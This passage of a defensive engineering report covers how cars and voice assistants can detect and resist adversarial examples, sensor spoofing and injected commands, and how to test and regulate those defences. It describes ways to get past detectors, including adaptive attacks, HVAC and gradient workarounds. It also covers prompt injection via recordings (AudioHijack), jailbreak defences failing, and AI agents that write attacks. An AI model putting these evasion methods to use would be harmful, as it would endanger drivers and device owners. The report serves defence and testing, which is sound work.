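DistriBlock avoids the second recognition. At each step, a speech recogniser assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, expected an attack to make these probabilities less decisive. One of their measures is the entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

which is low when one token dominates. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits. For 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.85 bits. DistriBlock also measures how abruptly the probabilities change from one step to the next, since genuine speech changes gradually. It reduces each measure to one score per recording and flags recordings whose scores would be unusual for genuine speech.

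Calculating the entropy adds negligible computation. With 250 steps and 1,000 possible tokens, it takes 250,000 small calculations, while a recogniser with 10 million weights performs about 2.5 billion multiplications over the same steps. But the manufacturer needs access to the token probabilities, which a cloud transcription service may not provide.

Pizarro and colleagues tested recognisers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The detector's area under the curve averaged 0.99 for distinguishing targeted attacks from clean speech and 0.97 for distinguishing them from noisy speech. The second figure matters more for a car, where almost all speech is noisy.

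An adaptive attack can still get past the detector by keeping its score close to the average for genuine speech. Against one version of DistriBlock, such attacks produced the attacker's sentence almost perfectly, but they needed much more noise, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 31–54 decibels to 5–18. Pizarro and colleagues argue that people and simple filters can detect this much noise more easily. That is plausible in a quiet room, but the noisy genuine recordings in the same study had ratios of 5 to 8 decibels, so the noise level alone would not reveal the attack in a moving car.

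### Choosing checks for a product

No single check catches every way an unwanted command can reach a device. The table shows what each check can be expected to catch, based on how it works and how researchers have tested it.

| Sound | Ultrasonic filter or cover | Liveness detection | Comparing transcripts | Recogniser's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command or cloned voice from a loudspeaker | No | Yes | No | No |
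| Ultrasonic command | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Adversarial sound over the air | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the attack is not adaptive | Yes, if the attack is not adaptive |
| Altered recording supplied as a file | No | No | Poor against AudioHijack | Not established for language models |
| Visitor or passenger speaking | No | No | No | No |

For a smart speaker, liveness detection deserves priority because it stops the easiest attacks. A car can compare the microphone signal with its own playback and use the direction of a sound to identify the driver's voice. If the assistant accepts recordings as files, none of the microphone checks apply, so the manufacturer has to limit what a recording can make the assistant do.

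An earbud has few microphones and little memory, so it can't run ArrayID. Its keyword spotter produces a label instead of a transcript, but the same two ideas still apply. The chip can calculate the entropy of the spotter's output with very little computation. When the spotter detects a wake word, the chip can also transform the sound and run the model again, which takes 1.5 ms on the audio processor from the earlier example at its fast setting. With only a few possible labels, the two results either match or they don't, and the manufacturer has to measure how often the transformation changes the label of a genuine command.

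Wrong rejections add up when a product combines several checks. If three checks each independently reject 1% of genuine commands, together they reject about 3%. An owner who gives 20 commands a day would have to repeat one roughly every other day.

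## Checking outputs against other evidence and limiting what they can trigger

A product can check a model's answer without examining the image or sound that produced it. A car that reads an 80 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street usually also has a map, a radar that measures the speed of nearby vehicles, and a record of what the camera detected a moment earlier. Comparing a few of these numbers takes microseconds, while another forward pass takes 12 ms on the example detector. The check doesn't depend on the model being robust, because it works the same way whether a sticker, a projector or a dirty lens caused the error.

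*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reviews nine defences for self-driving software, six of which rely on consistency checks like these. It also warns that some defences won't fit on vehicles with no spare hardware capacity, so checks that reuse data the car has already computed have an advantage.

### Is the sign plausible?

The simplest check is to compare each speed limit the car reads with a list of those that exist in the country. Some cars on sale appear to lack even this check. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes British road tests by Thatcham Research in which all three cars tested displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate harshly. Thatcham recommends filtering these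 values out.

No attacker caused those errors. At the points where the limit changed, the best car was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 74.3%. A plausibility check would therefore be useful in everyday driving. A check against a national list of speed limits would have rejected McAfee's 85 mph reading in Britain, where the highest limit is 70 mph, but not in the United States, where a toll road in Texas has an 85 mph limit.

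A map narrows the list to one road, but it may be out of date or lack a temporary limit at roadworks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers speed assistance in new cars, therefore states that a real numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. It also mentions that signs could be manipulated, and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the actual limit. A carmaker can't discard every sign that contradicts the map. But the regulation aims to keep cars at or below the limit, so a car can display a higher limit at once and still wait before speeding up.

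Earlier frames are a third source of evidence. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives an example in which the detected sign suddenly changes from a stop sign to a speed limit sign. The response from the language model GPT-4 described the change as implausible and recommended that the car assume the first reading was correct and prepare to stop. A few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rule. The rule doesn't help if the attack works from the first frame onward, and if a false reading is followed by a correct one, the rule keeps the false one.

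### A rule for a sudden 80 km/h sign

Suppose cruise control is holding 30 km/h when the camera reads an 80 km/h sign. The rule below is an illustration, not one from a production car.

1. Discard the reading if 80 is not a legal limit in the country, or if the camera read a different number in more than a fifth of the frames.
2. Otherwise, display 80.
3. Keep cruise control at 30 until the map, the traffic or the driver supports the new limit. The map supports it if it shows an 80 limit starting within 100 metres. Traffic supports it if at least three nearby vehicles have a median speed above 65 km/h.

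| Situation | Map | Traffic | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign in town | 30 | 32 km/h | Stays at 30 and asks the driver |
| Altered sign, other drivers speeding | 30 | 52 km/h | Stays at 30 and asks the driver |
| Edge of town | 80 in 40 m | none | Accepts 80 |
| New road missing from the map | 30 | 76 km/h | Accepts 80 |
| Same new road, empty | 30 | none | Stays at 30 and asks the driver |

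In the last row, the rule wrongly holds the car back, and the driver has to press a button. Wrongly accepting the sign is much worse, because a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, compared with about 4 metres from 30 km/h. In a car that remembers signs, the rule has to cover the stored limit as well as the current reading.

False low limits need a different rule, because the car can't ignore a roadworks sign until its map shows the same limit. It works better to limit how the car responds. If a carmaker fits automatic speed control, the European Commission's rules cap its deceleration at 3 m/s² and let the driver override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Slowing from 130 to 30 km/h then takes at least nine seconds and 206 metres, which gives an attentive driver time to react.

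Map checks get worse as the car ages. The same rules require map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, after which the manufacturer may charge. An owner who stops updating will see more disagreements between genuine signs and the map.

### Does the object move like what it claims to be?

A sticker or a screen can make a detector label a car as a person, but the object still moves like a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a check based on this mismatch. A small recurrent network, which processes sequences, predicts an object's class from the shape and movement of its bounding boxes over several frames. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

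PercepGuard detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks and 85.6% of adaptive attacks, which also changed the shape of the bounding boxes. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in simulated scenes. An attacker can make a box tall and narrow like a pedestrian's, but can't easily make an object moving with traffic appear to move at walking speed. In road experiments with a television or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

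The check's false alarm rate was up to 5%. A car that tracks 100 objects on a short city drive could have five false alarms, so an alarm should make the car more cautious but shouldn't trigger emergency braking. The check also covers only wrong labels, not objects the detector misses completely.

Movement between scans can also reveal false lidar objects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares successive lidar scans and reports detecting more than 98% of spoofed cars on average.

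### Two sensors are better than one only if they fail separately

Suppose a camera check and a lidar check each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. If the lidar check misses half of the attacks that the camera check misses, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% get past both. If it misses all of them, 10% get past both, the same as with the camera check alone.

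A few attacks that fool both sensors are enough to remove most of the benefit of using two. If each sensor's check misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. Now suppose 5% of attacks use an object that always defeats both checks, and each check independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 5% + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%.

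*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing the shape of an ordinary road object, such as a traffic cone, can hide it from both sensors, because shape affects both the image and the lidar points. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded driving scenes, using the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. A lidar on a real vehicle missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature test scene the object evaded both sensors at 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

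Cao and colleagues knew the software's weights, and no full-size car drove into the object. But about 75% of the attacks transferred to other fusion algorithms, and the researchers released their code, which makes the attacks easier to copy.

Cars that combine radar with cameras and lidar can still be fooled. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack using cardboard with a colour patch for the camera and metal foil that deflects radar. The cardboard also adds or blocks lidar points. Two small pieces continuously hid a vehicle from a real test car with all three sensors. The attackers needed full knowledge of the fusion system and had to hold the pieces in exact positions, for example with drones. Making the radar more sensitive would expose the hidden vehicle, but Zhu and colleagues point out that echoes from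 trees and lamp posts would then cause frequent braking.

### When fusion ignores the sensor that is right

An attacker may not need to fool every sensor, because many fusion models depend mainly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked one sensor at a time in five models that combine a camera with radar. The table shows four of these models. The starting scores differ because the two tests were run separately.

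| Model and measure | Camera images strongly blurred | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection score (higher is better) | 0.473 → 0.354 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| RADIANT, detection score | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.370 |
| Cam&mmWave, average depth error (lower is better) | 2.04 → 10.42 | 2.04 → 2.09 |
| DORN, average depth error | 2.38 → 10.33 | 2.26 → 2.31 |

The models look robust to radar attacks partly because they make little use of radar. Detection models commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the model misses a pedestrian in the camera image, it discards the radar echo that could have revealed the mistake. The simulated attacks used ordinary blur, so an optimised attack might do more damage.

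*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports a similar weakness in models that combine a camera with lidar. The attack targets only the camera, although lidar contributes more to the models' accuracy.

A carmaker should compare the sensors' outputs before fusing them. The car should respond to a strong radar echo that stays in its path for half a second, even if the camera shows an empty road. Zhou, Wu and colleagues likewise recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and checking whether the sensors agree.

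Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real either. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted 342 of them (85.5%). They copied the objects from real scenes and inserted them digitally, so the test assumes an attacker can produce two convincing signals. The detector, PointPillars, normally uses only lidar points, so the camera images may have contributed little. Carrying out the attack on a road would require two devices that stay aligned and synchronised as the car moves.

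### Checking a spoken command against the road

A voice command can also conflict with other sensor data. Guan, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a spoken driving command matches what the camera shows (*Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). The command "stop" counted as genuine when the camera showed a stop sign and as an attack when it showed a right-turn sign.

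The dataset combined recordings of four words ("go", "left", "right" and "stop") with 1,200 photographs of traffic signs. The best network was 99% accurate on matching pairs and 89.2% accurate on mismatched ones. The smallest network, which stores each weight as 1 or −1, was only 68.2% accurate on mismatched pairs. Guan and colleagues played no ultrasound and used no sensor other than the camera, so the study shows that a network can match words to signs but not that it can detect an injected command.

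The idea also has a basic flaw, because an attacker can wait until the car reaches a matching sign, and a passenger may have a good reason to say "stop" where there isn't one. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the camera would cause false alarms.

Simpler facts are more useful for the commands that products accept today, and checking them doesn't require a trained network. For example, a car can refuse to open its boot while it is moving, and a smart speaker can ask for confirmation before unlocking the front door if the owner's phone is not at home.

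### Limits on what a command can do

If an unwanted command passes every check, the harm depends on what the product allows that command to trigger. Ordinary code outside the model must enforce limits on what commands can trigger, because limits inside the model are unreliable once an attacker controls it.

| Requested action | Suitable limit |
|---|---|
| Play music or set a timer | None |
| Read private messages aloud | Speaker verification |
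| Send a message | Show the recipient and text, then ask for a button press |
| Buy something, unlock a door or start a car | Confirmation on the owner's phone, or a PIN with few attempts |
| Steer, brake or switch off a safety function | No voice access |

Confirmation helps most when it uses a different channel from the command. An attacker who can inject "unlock the door" through ultrasound can also inject "yes", but can't press a button on the steering wheel. A spoken PIN is weaker than a button press because someone may overhear or record it. Limiting the number of guesses also helps. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three guesses succeed 0.03% of the time, but with unlimited guesses at five seconds each, an attacker would find the PIN in about seven hours on average.

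Speaker verification keeps a guest from hearing the owner's messages, but a good voice clone may pass it, so it shouldn't be the only protection for a lock. Adding liveness detection makes it stronger.

An assistant based on a language model also needs limits on its tools. A model that is transcribing a meeting does not need to send email. A sensible rule is that once the model starts to process a recording or message from someone else, it loses permission to use any tool that sends data out or changes something, unless the user confirms the specific action. This would interrupt the AudioHijack attack that emailed the user's calendar to a stranger, even if the model followed the injected command every time.

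Users approve some requests without reading them. If an attack makes the model request an action 80% of the time and users wrongly approve 10% of those requests, the attack still succeeds 8% of the time. Requiring approval only for risky actions keeps users more attentive.

Products already have some of these limits. Alexa checks the speaker's voice before performing some private functions, and voice commands usually can't control a car's steering or brakes. Amazon's and Google's assistants have long supported a spoken PIN for unlocking doors. Settings differ between models and countries, so an evaluator should try every risky command on the finished product with its default settings.

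### What to do when the checks disagree

When two sources disagree, the product often can't determine which is wrong, so it needs a fallback that is acceptable in either case. A speaker can keep the door locked until the user confirms the request on a phone. A car can keep its current speed, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and alert the driver. If the sources disagree about an obstacle in the car's path, the car should start slowing before the disagreement is resolved.

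The fallback has to be mild because most disagreements will come from ordinary errors, and drivers might tolerate a few prompts a day but not a few unexplained stops. At the error rates Thatcham measured, a driver who passes 20 speed limit changes a day would get about two wrong readings in the best car and five in the worst.

An attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies attacks that make a self-driving car's planning software too cautious, so that the car stops unnecessarily or never reaches its destination. It cites a Waymo vehicle that got stuck in the middle of a road and forced other drivers into the opposite lane. Nobody had attacked that car, and the cause is unknown, but the incident shows that stopping isn't always safe.

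In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, so an attacker doesn't need an adversarial example to stop a slow robotaxi. By the dominance rule, a carmaker should worry less about attacks that do the same thing with more effort, and more about a poster beside a motorway that makes every passing car of one model brake. To reduce that danger, the car can slow gently at first and brake hard only if a source that the poster can't influence, such as radar, also detects an obstacle. This protects against false obstacles but may delay braking for a real one that radar misses, so the carmaker has to test both cases.

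Voice products have a smaller version of this problem. If a speaker ignores all commands for ten minutes after each suspicious sound, a neighbour can block voice commands all day by playing one short clip every ten minutes. Without the lockout, the neighbour would have to keep making noise. The speaker should reject only the suspicious command and have a button that always works.

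## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Many of the results so far, including those for PatchBlock, come from attacks whose designers had never seen the defence. Most of the defences that researchers later re-tested with adaptive attacks failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

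### Hidden gradients

The seven defences that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke all relied on hiding the gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, or ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. New attacks that worked around these obstacles cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

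The three-weight classifier from the first section shows how rounding can mislead a tester. It gives the stop sign x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) a score of 0.3, and any budget above 0.05 can change the classification. Suppose a defence rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before classification. As with quantisation, the gradient is now zero, so FGSM has no direction to move in and fails at every budget, which makes the defence look perfect.

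The attacker can run the real defence on the forward pass but compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. This recovers the original gradient, (2, −3, 1). With a budget of 0.06, the attack produces (0.44, 0.26, 0.24), which the defence rounds to (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), giving a score of −0.3. Attacks with budgets below 0.05 still fail, but they also failed without the defence, so the rounding has added no protection.

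This substitution works whenever the output of the defence's cleaning step is close to its input. Other cleaning steps each need their own smooth approximation. The attack should use the approximation only to calculate gradients, because using it on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless in the 2018 tests.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading machine learning conferences and bypassed them all. Their attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

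Another mistake was to optimise the wrong quantity. Suppose a product has a classifier and a detector. Let c be negative when the classifier is fooled and s be negative when the detector stays silent, so the attacker needs both below zero. A tester might minimise the sum c + s. This favours an input with c = −5 and s = 2, which total −3, over one with c = −0.5 and s = −0.5, which total −1, even though the first sets off the detector and the second gets through. Minimising the larger of the two numbers picks the second input. If the tester minimises the sum, even a perfect search can miss a successful attack, and the tester may wrongly credit the defence.

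One of the thirteen defences, built for speech recognisers, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Ordinary adversarial recordings usually fail this check. An attacker who knows about it can optimise the recording for both transcripts at once, much as the adaptive attack on WaveGuard did.

Defences for language models have since failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions withstood adaptive attacks. It also reports that simple gradient algorithms break image defences far more effectively than people can, but that skilled people still found attacks on language models that automated methods missed. A carmaker testing a sign detector therefore mainly needs good attack code, while the maker of an assistant built on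 a language model also needs testers who are good at writing prompts that get past its defences.

### The order of the tests

A manufacturer can start with the fastest experiments and move to the slower ones:

1. Attack the whole pipeline with the defence running, using gradients and full knowledge of its settings. Include resizing, noise reduction, tracking and the final decision, because an attack on the bare model may not survive them.
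2. Replace every step that has no usable gradient with an approximation, and average the gradient over many runs of every random step.
3. Try attacks that need no gradient, such as random search, estimates from repeated queries, and transfer from an undefended copy of the model.
4. Print the successful patterns or play the successful sounds, then record them with the product's own camera or microphone.
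5. Repeat the test in a moving vehicle or a furnished room, and score what the product does.

In the fourth step, the tester should optimise the attack against the defence again, this time with random changes of angle, lighting or room echo. Otherwise the attack may fail because of the printer or loudspeaker, and the tester will wrongly attribute the failure to the defence. Three control runs help to separate these effects: the attack with the defence switched off, a meaningless pattern or noise of the same size, and a clean sign or command.

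A defence that fails in tests on files but works in the vehicle may still be useful, but its protection depends on conditions that an attacker can try to overcome. If every attack fails on files, the tester should check the attacks for faults before booking a test track.

### Signs of a faulty test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest the attack is failing for the wrong reason.

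| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An unlimited perturbation doesn't always succeed | The attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a tree |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every smaller change is still allowed |
| One step works better than many | Many small corrected steps should find at least as much |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
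| Random guessing finds examples that gradients miss | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |

The rounding example fails the first check because FGSM fails even with an unlimited budget. The 8-bit model that Costa and Pinto tested shows a pattern like the one in the fourth check, since transferred examples fooled it far more often than a direct attack did.

A defence can pass all five checks and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, make this point about defences that add random noise inside the network. The checks are therefore useful only for finding flawed tests.

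### Evading a detector of hidden voice commands

Hidden voice commands are recordings garbled so that people hear noise but a speech recogniser still detects a command. They sound so unlike normal speech that a classifier trained on examples of both can easily tell them apart, and for a time this defence seemed to solve the problem.

In 2021 researchers presented HVAC, an attack designed around how these classifiers work. The classifiers measured acoustic features over the whole recording, but the recogniser needs only the parts that contain speech. HVAC combines the garbled command with a normal recording of the same command, so that the overall measurements look normal. It then changes the speed and pitch to keep people from understanding the result. In tests over the air, an average of about 94% of the commands got past the classifiers.

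Averaging is a weakness because normal sound in a recording can offset the garbled sound. Suppose a detector scores garbled sound 0.9 and normal sound 0.1, and raises an alarm when a recording's average score exceeds 0.5. A fully garbled recording averages 0.9 and triggers the alarm. If only 40% of it is garbled, the average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the detector raises no alarm.

The obvious repair is to score short windows and raise an alarm if any of them looks garbled, but this increases false alarms. If a command contains ten windows and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the device rejects 9.6% of genuine commands. The attacker can also adapt again by making each window look more normal, so the repaired detector needs a new adaptive test.

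The 94% measures how often HVAC evaded the detector, but a successful attack must also trigger the assistant. In 2023 measurements by Wang, Yan and colleagues, garbled speech played over the air rarely triggered finished assistants. A manufacturer should therefore count how often a command both passes the detector and makes the device act.

### How many runs are enough

If an attack works with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

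p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails in all 3 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. After 30 failures the limit is 9.5%, and after 300 it is 1%. For more than about 30 runs with no successes, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. One success in 30 runs raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

The traffic sign study drove each combination of car, sign and attack three times, so a sticker that failed all three times might still work more than half the time. Three runs are enough to find attacks that nearly always succeed, but far too few to show that a product is safe. At two minutes a run, 300 runs take ten hours of driving, which is practical for a carmaker's few most dangerous cases.

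The runs have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one approach to a sign are closer to one run than to 300. Driving past it 300 times on one sunny afternoon still provides little evidence of how the defence performs in rain or at dusk.

Picking the best of many attacks also tends to overstate how well it works. Suppose a tester tries 100 stickers three times each, and every sticker truly works 10% of the time. There is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed at least twice, and so appear to work at least two-thirds of the time. The tester should still pick the most promising stickers this way, as an attacker would, but then measure them again in fresh runs.

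### False alarms and missed attacks

An error rate that looks small in a paper can make a product unusable. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them, each independently, raises 108 false alarms an hour. At the same error rate, a keyword spotter that makes a decision every 20 ms would raise 180.

Raising an alarm only after several frames are flagged greatly reduces this number but misses some short attacks. For the next table, we assume that errors are independent and that the attack is visible for exactly five frames.

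| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Caught, if the detector flags 90% of attacked frames | Caught, if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one frame | 108 | almost 100% | 97% |
| Three out of five frames | 0.0006 | 99% | 50% |
| All five frames | practically none | 59% | 3% |

The three-out-of-five rule looks excellent with a good detector, but an adaptive attack may reduce that detector to a mediocre one, and the rule then misses half the attacks.

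In real traffic the errors are not independent, because a billboard that confuses the detector usually does so in every frame until the car has passed. Suppose the 108 flagged frames come from ten billboards, each causing about eleven in a row. The car then raises around ten alarms an hour under any rule in the table, and only better training data or a different check will remove them. Because the errors are correlated, a manufacturer has to measure false alarms on long recordings of ordinary driving instead of multiplying error rates. To show at 95% confidence that there is less than one false alarm per 100 hours, it needs 300 hours of driving without one.

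Raising the detector's threshold is the other way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacked frames follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 3.09, the detector gives the 108 false alarms an hour and misses 18% of attacked frames. Raising the threshold to 4.26 reduces the false alarms to about one an hour, but the detector then misses 60% of attacked frames.

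Averaging the scores of four frames is far better if their errors are independent, because it halves the spread, but it doesn't help if the errors are perfectly correlated. With independent errors, a threshold of 2.13 on the average gives about one false alarm an hour and misses only 0.01% of attacks that last all four frames.

An attacker who knows the three-out-of-five rule could also evade it by showing the false sign on a screen in only two of every five frames. That might be enough in a car that stores the signs it detects. The alarm should therefore require no more frames than the car needs to accept a sign, or the car should wait for the check before storing the sign.

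### Attacks written by AI systems

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. AI systems can now do part of this analysis.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how often AI agents can break defences. It gives an agent a defence's code and 1,000 images, and counts the defence as broken if the agent's altered images cut its accuracy to less than half. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 rewritten as tidy exercises. In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the research code, while another model broke 21% of the research code. By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research code and several agents combined broke 37%, compared with 87% of the exercises.

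Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The agent that broke 21% got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a repeated attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. A manufacturer can make the test more demanding by giving the agent a version of its defence that already runs and has usable gradients. Attacking a defence cost between about $0.50 and $4 in 2025, so manufacturers have little reason to skip the test.

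Those models are now well behind current ones, and newer results mostly concern language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones. The agents mainly recombined and tuned known ideas, and did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. The paper argues that an automated adaptive attack should be the minimum test for any defence. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that attacks discovered by AI agents succeeded 47.0% of the time on new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier search method, and took fewer queries to find.

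Some defences hold up much better than others. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested automated attacks that hide instructions in the data an assistant reads. Against DataFilter, which tries to remove these instructions, the attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time, up from 5.7% for the best earlier attack. Against Progent, which restricts the tools an assistant may use, the success rate rose only from 5.1% to 7.7%. These results favour the limits on tools described in the previous section over any filter that has to recognise an attack.

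Criminals already use AI agents against ordinary software. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, describes Check Point Research's analysis of a platform where attackers set a goal and leave agents to find and exploit the weaknesses. AI also helps with repairs, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that the balance between attack and repair varies by system and type of weakness. It also warns that a repair may stop the original attack but fail against the next one.

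### What this does to the expertise score

The feasibility rating gives 6 points to an attack that needs an expert and 3 to one that needs a proficient person. If an AI agent can supply the missing knowledge, the lower score is the safer assumption for any attack computed in software. An agent may also shorten the work, so the last column below moves each attack to the next shorter time band as well.

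| First attacker | Earlier rating | Expertise 3 instead of 6 | Less time as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised sticker, secret model | 35, very low | 32, very low | 19, medium |
| Poster that only the car reads as a sign | 15, medium | 12, high | 9, high |
| Adversarial noise over the air, public weights | 18, medium | 15, medium | 12, high |

Expertise alone changes only one of the three ratings. For the sticker, the time saved matters much more than expertise. The ratings for followers hardly change, because copying a published attack never required an expert.

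These lower scores are a precaution, because none of the studies above had an agent attack a finished car or speaker. To do that, the agent would have to extract the model and wait for each printed pattern or played sound to be tested. An agent can't reduce the points for equipment or opportunity, so attacks that depend on careful work with lasers or lenses should keep their expert score for now. The manufacturer can check whether the lower scores are justified for its own product by giving a current agent and a proficient engineer a month to break it.

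## Meeting the rules and maintaining the defence after sale

European rules for cars and consumer audio products require manufacturers to assess risks, test their defences and watch for new attacks after sale, but none of them sets a minimum level of resistance to adversarial examples. The table shows the status of each rule in December 2026.

| Rule | Products | Adversarial examples in its requirements | Status |
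|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | Not named, but the risk assessment must cover every relevant risk | In force |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles | Not named; governs software updates | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, and not directly to cars |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products other than cars | Not named | Reporting duty in force; the rest applies from 11 December 2027 |
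| EU radio equipment rules | Internet-connected radio products | Not named | In force until the Cyber Resilience Act replaces them |

### Cars

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model in Europe, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for that approval. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle exhaustively, apply proportionate defences and test them before approval. The approval authority then tests a sample vehicle, focusing on the risks rated high. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete.

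An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Two of them, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, clearly cover signal injection. The annex's example of the second is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a road sign fits less well, because it changes the scene without interfering with the sensor. A carmaker could also argue that stickers fall outside the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. That argument would be risky, because the assessment must also include "any other relevant risk" and published tests have shown that altered signs can change what a car does. The annex also suggests a suitable defence against manipulated sensor data, which is to compare data from different sources.

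UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer has to protect each update from tampering and check beforehand whether it affects a function that an authority has approved. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, lists ISO 24089 as the closest standard to this regulation and says Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434. Most carmakers follow the engineering process in ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. The feasibility rating used throughout this report also comes from that standard. Following the standard is one way to produce the evidence that Regulation 155 requires, but it is not itself a legal duty.

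Two safety standards cover related problems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a worn sign. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. If a 3 on a sign looks like an 8, the error falls under ISO 21448 when rust caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 when somebody did it with tape. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so the safety and security teams should share one set of tests. ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse, so it is unclear which team handles a plastic head placed in front of a driver-monitoring camera. The carmaker should assign that case to one of them.

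### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must prevent, detect and respond to "where appropriate".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

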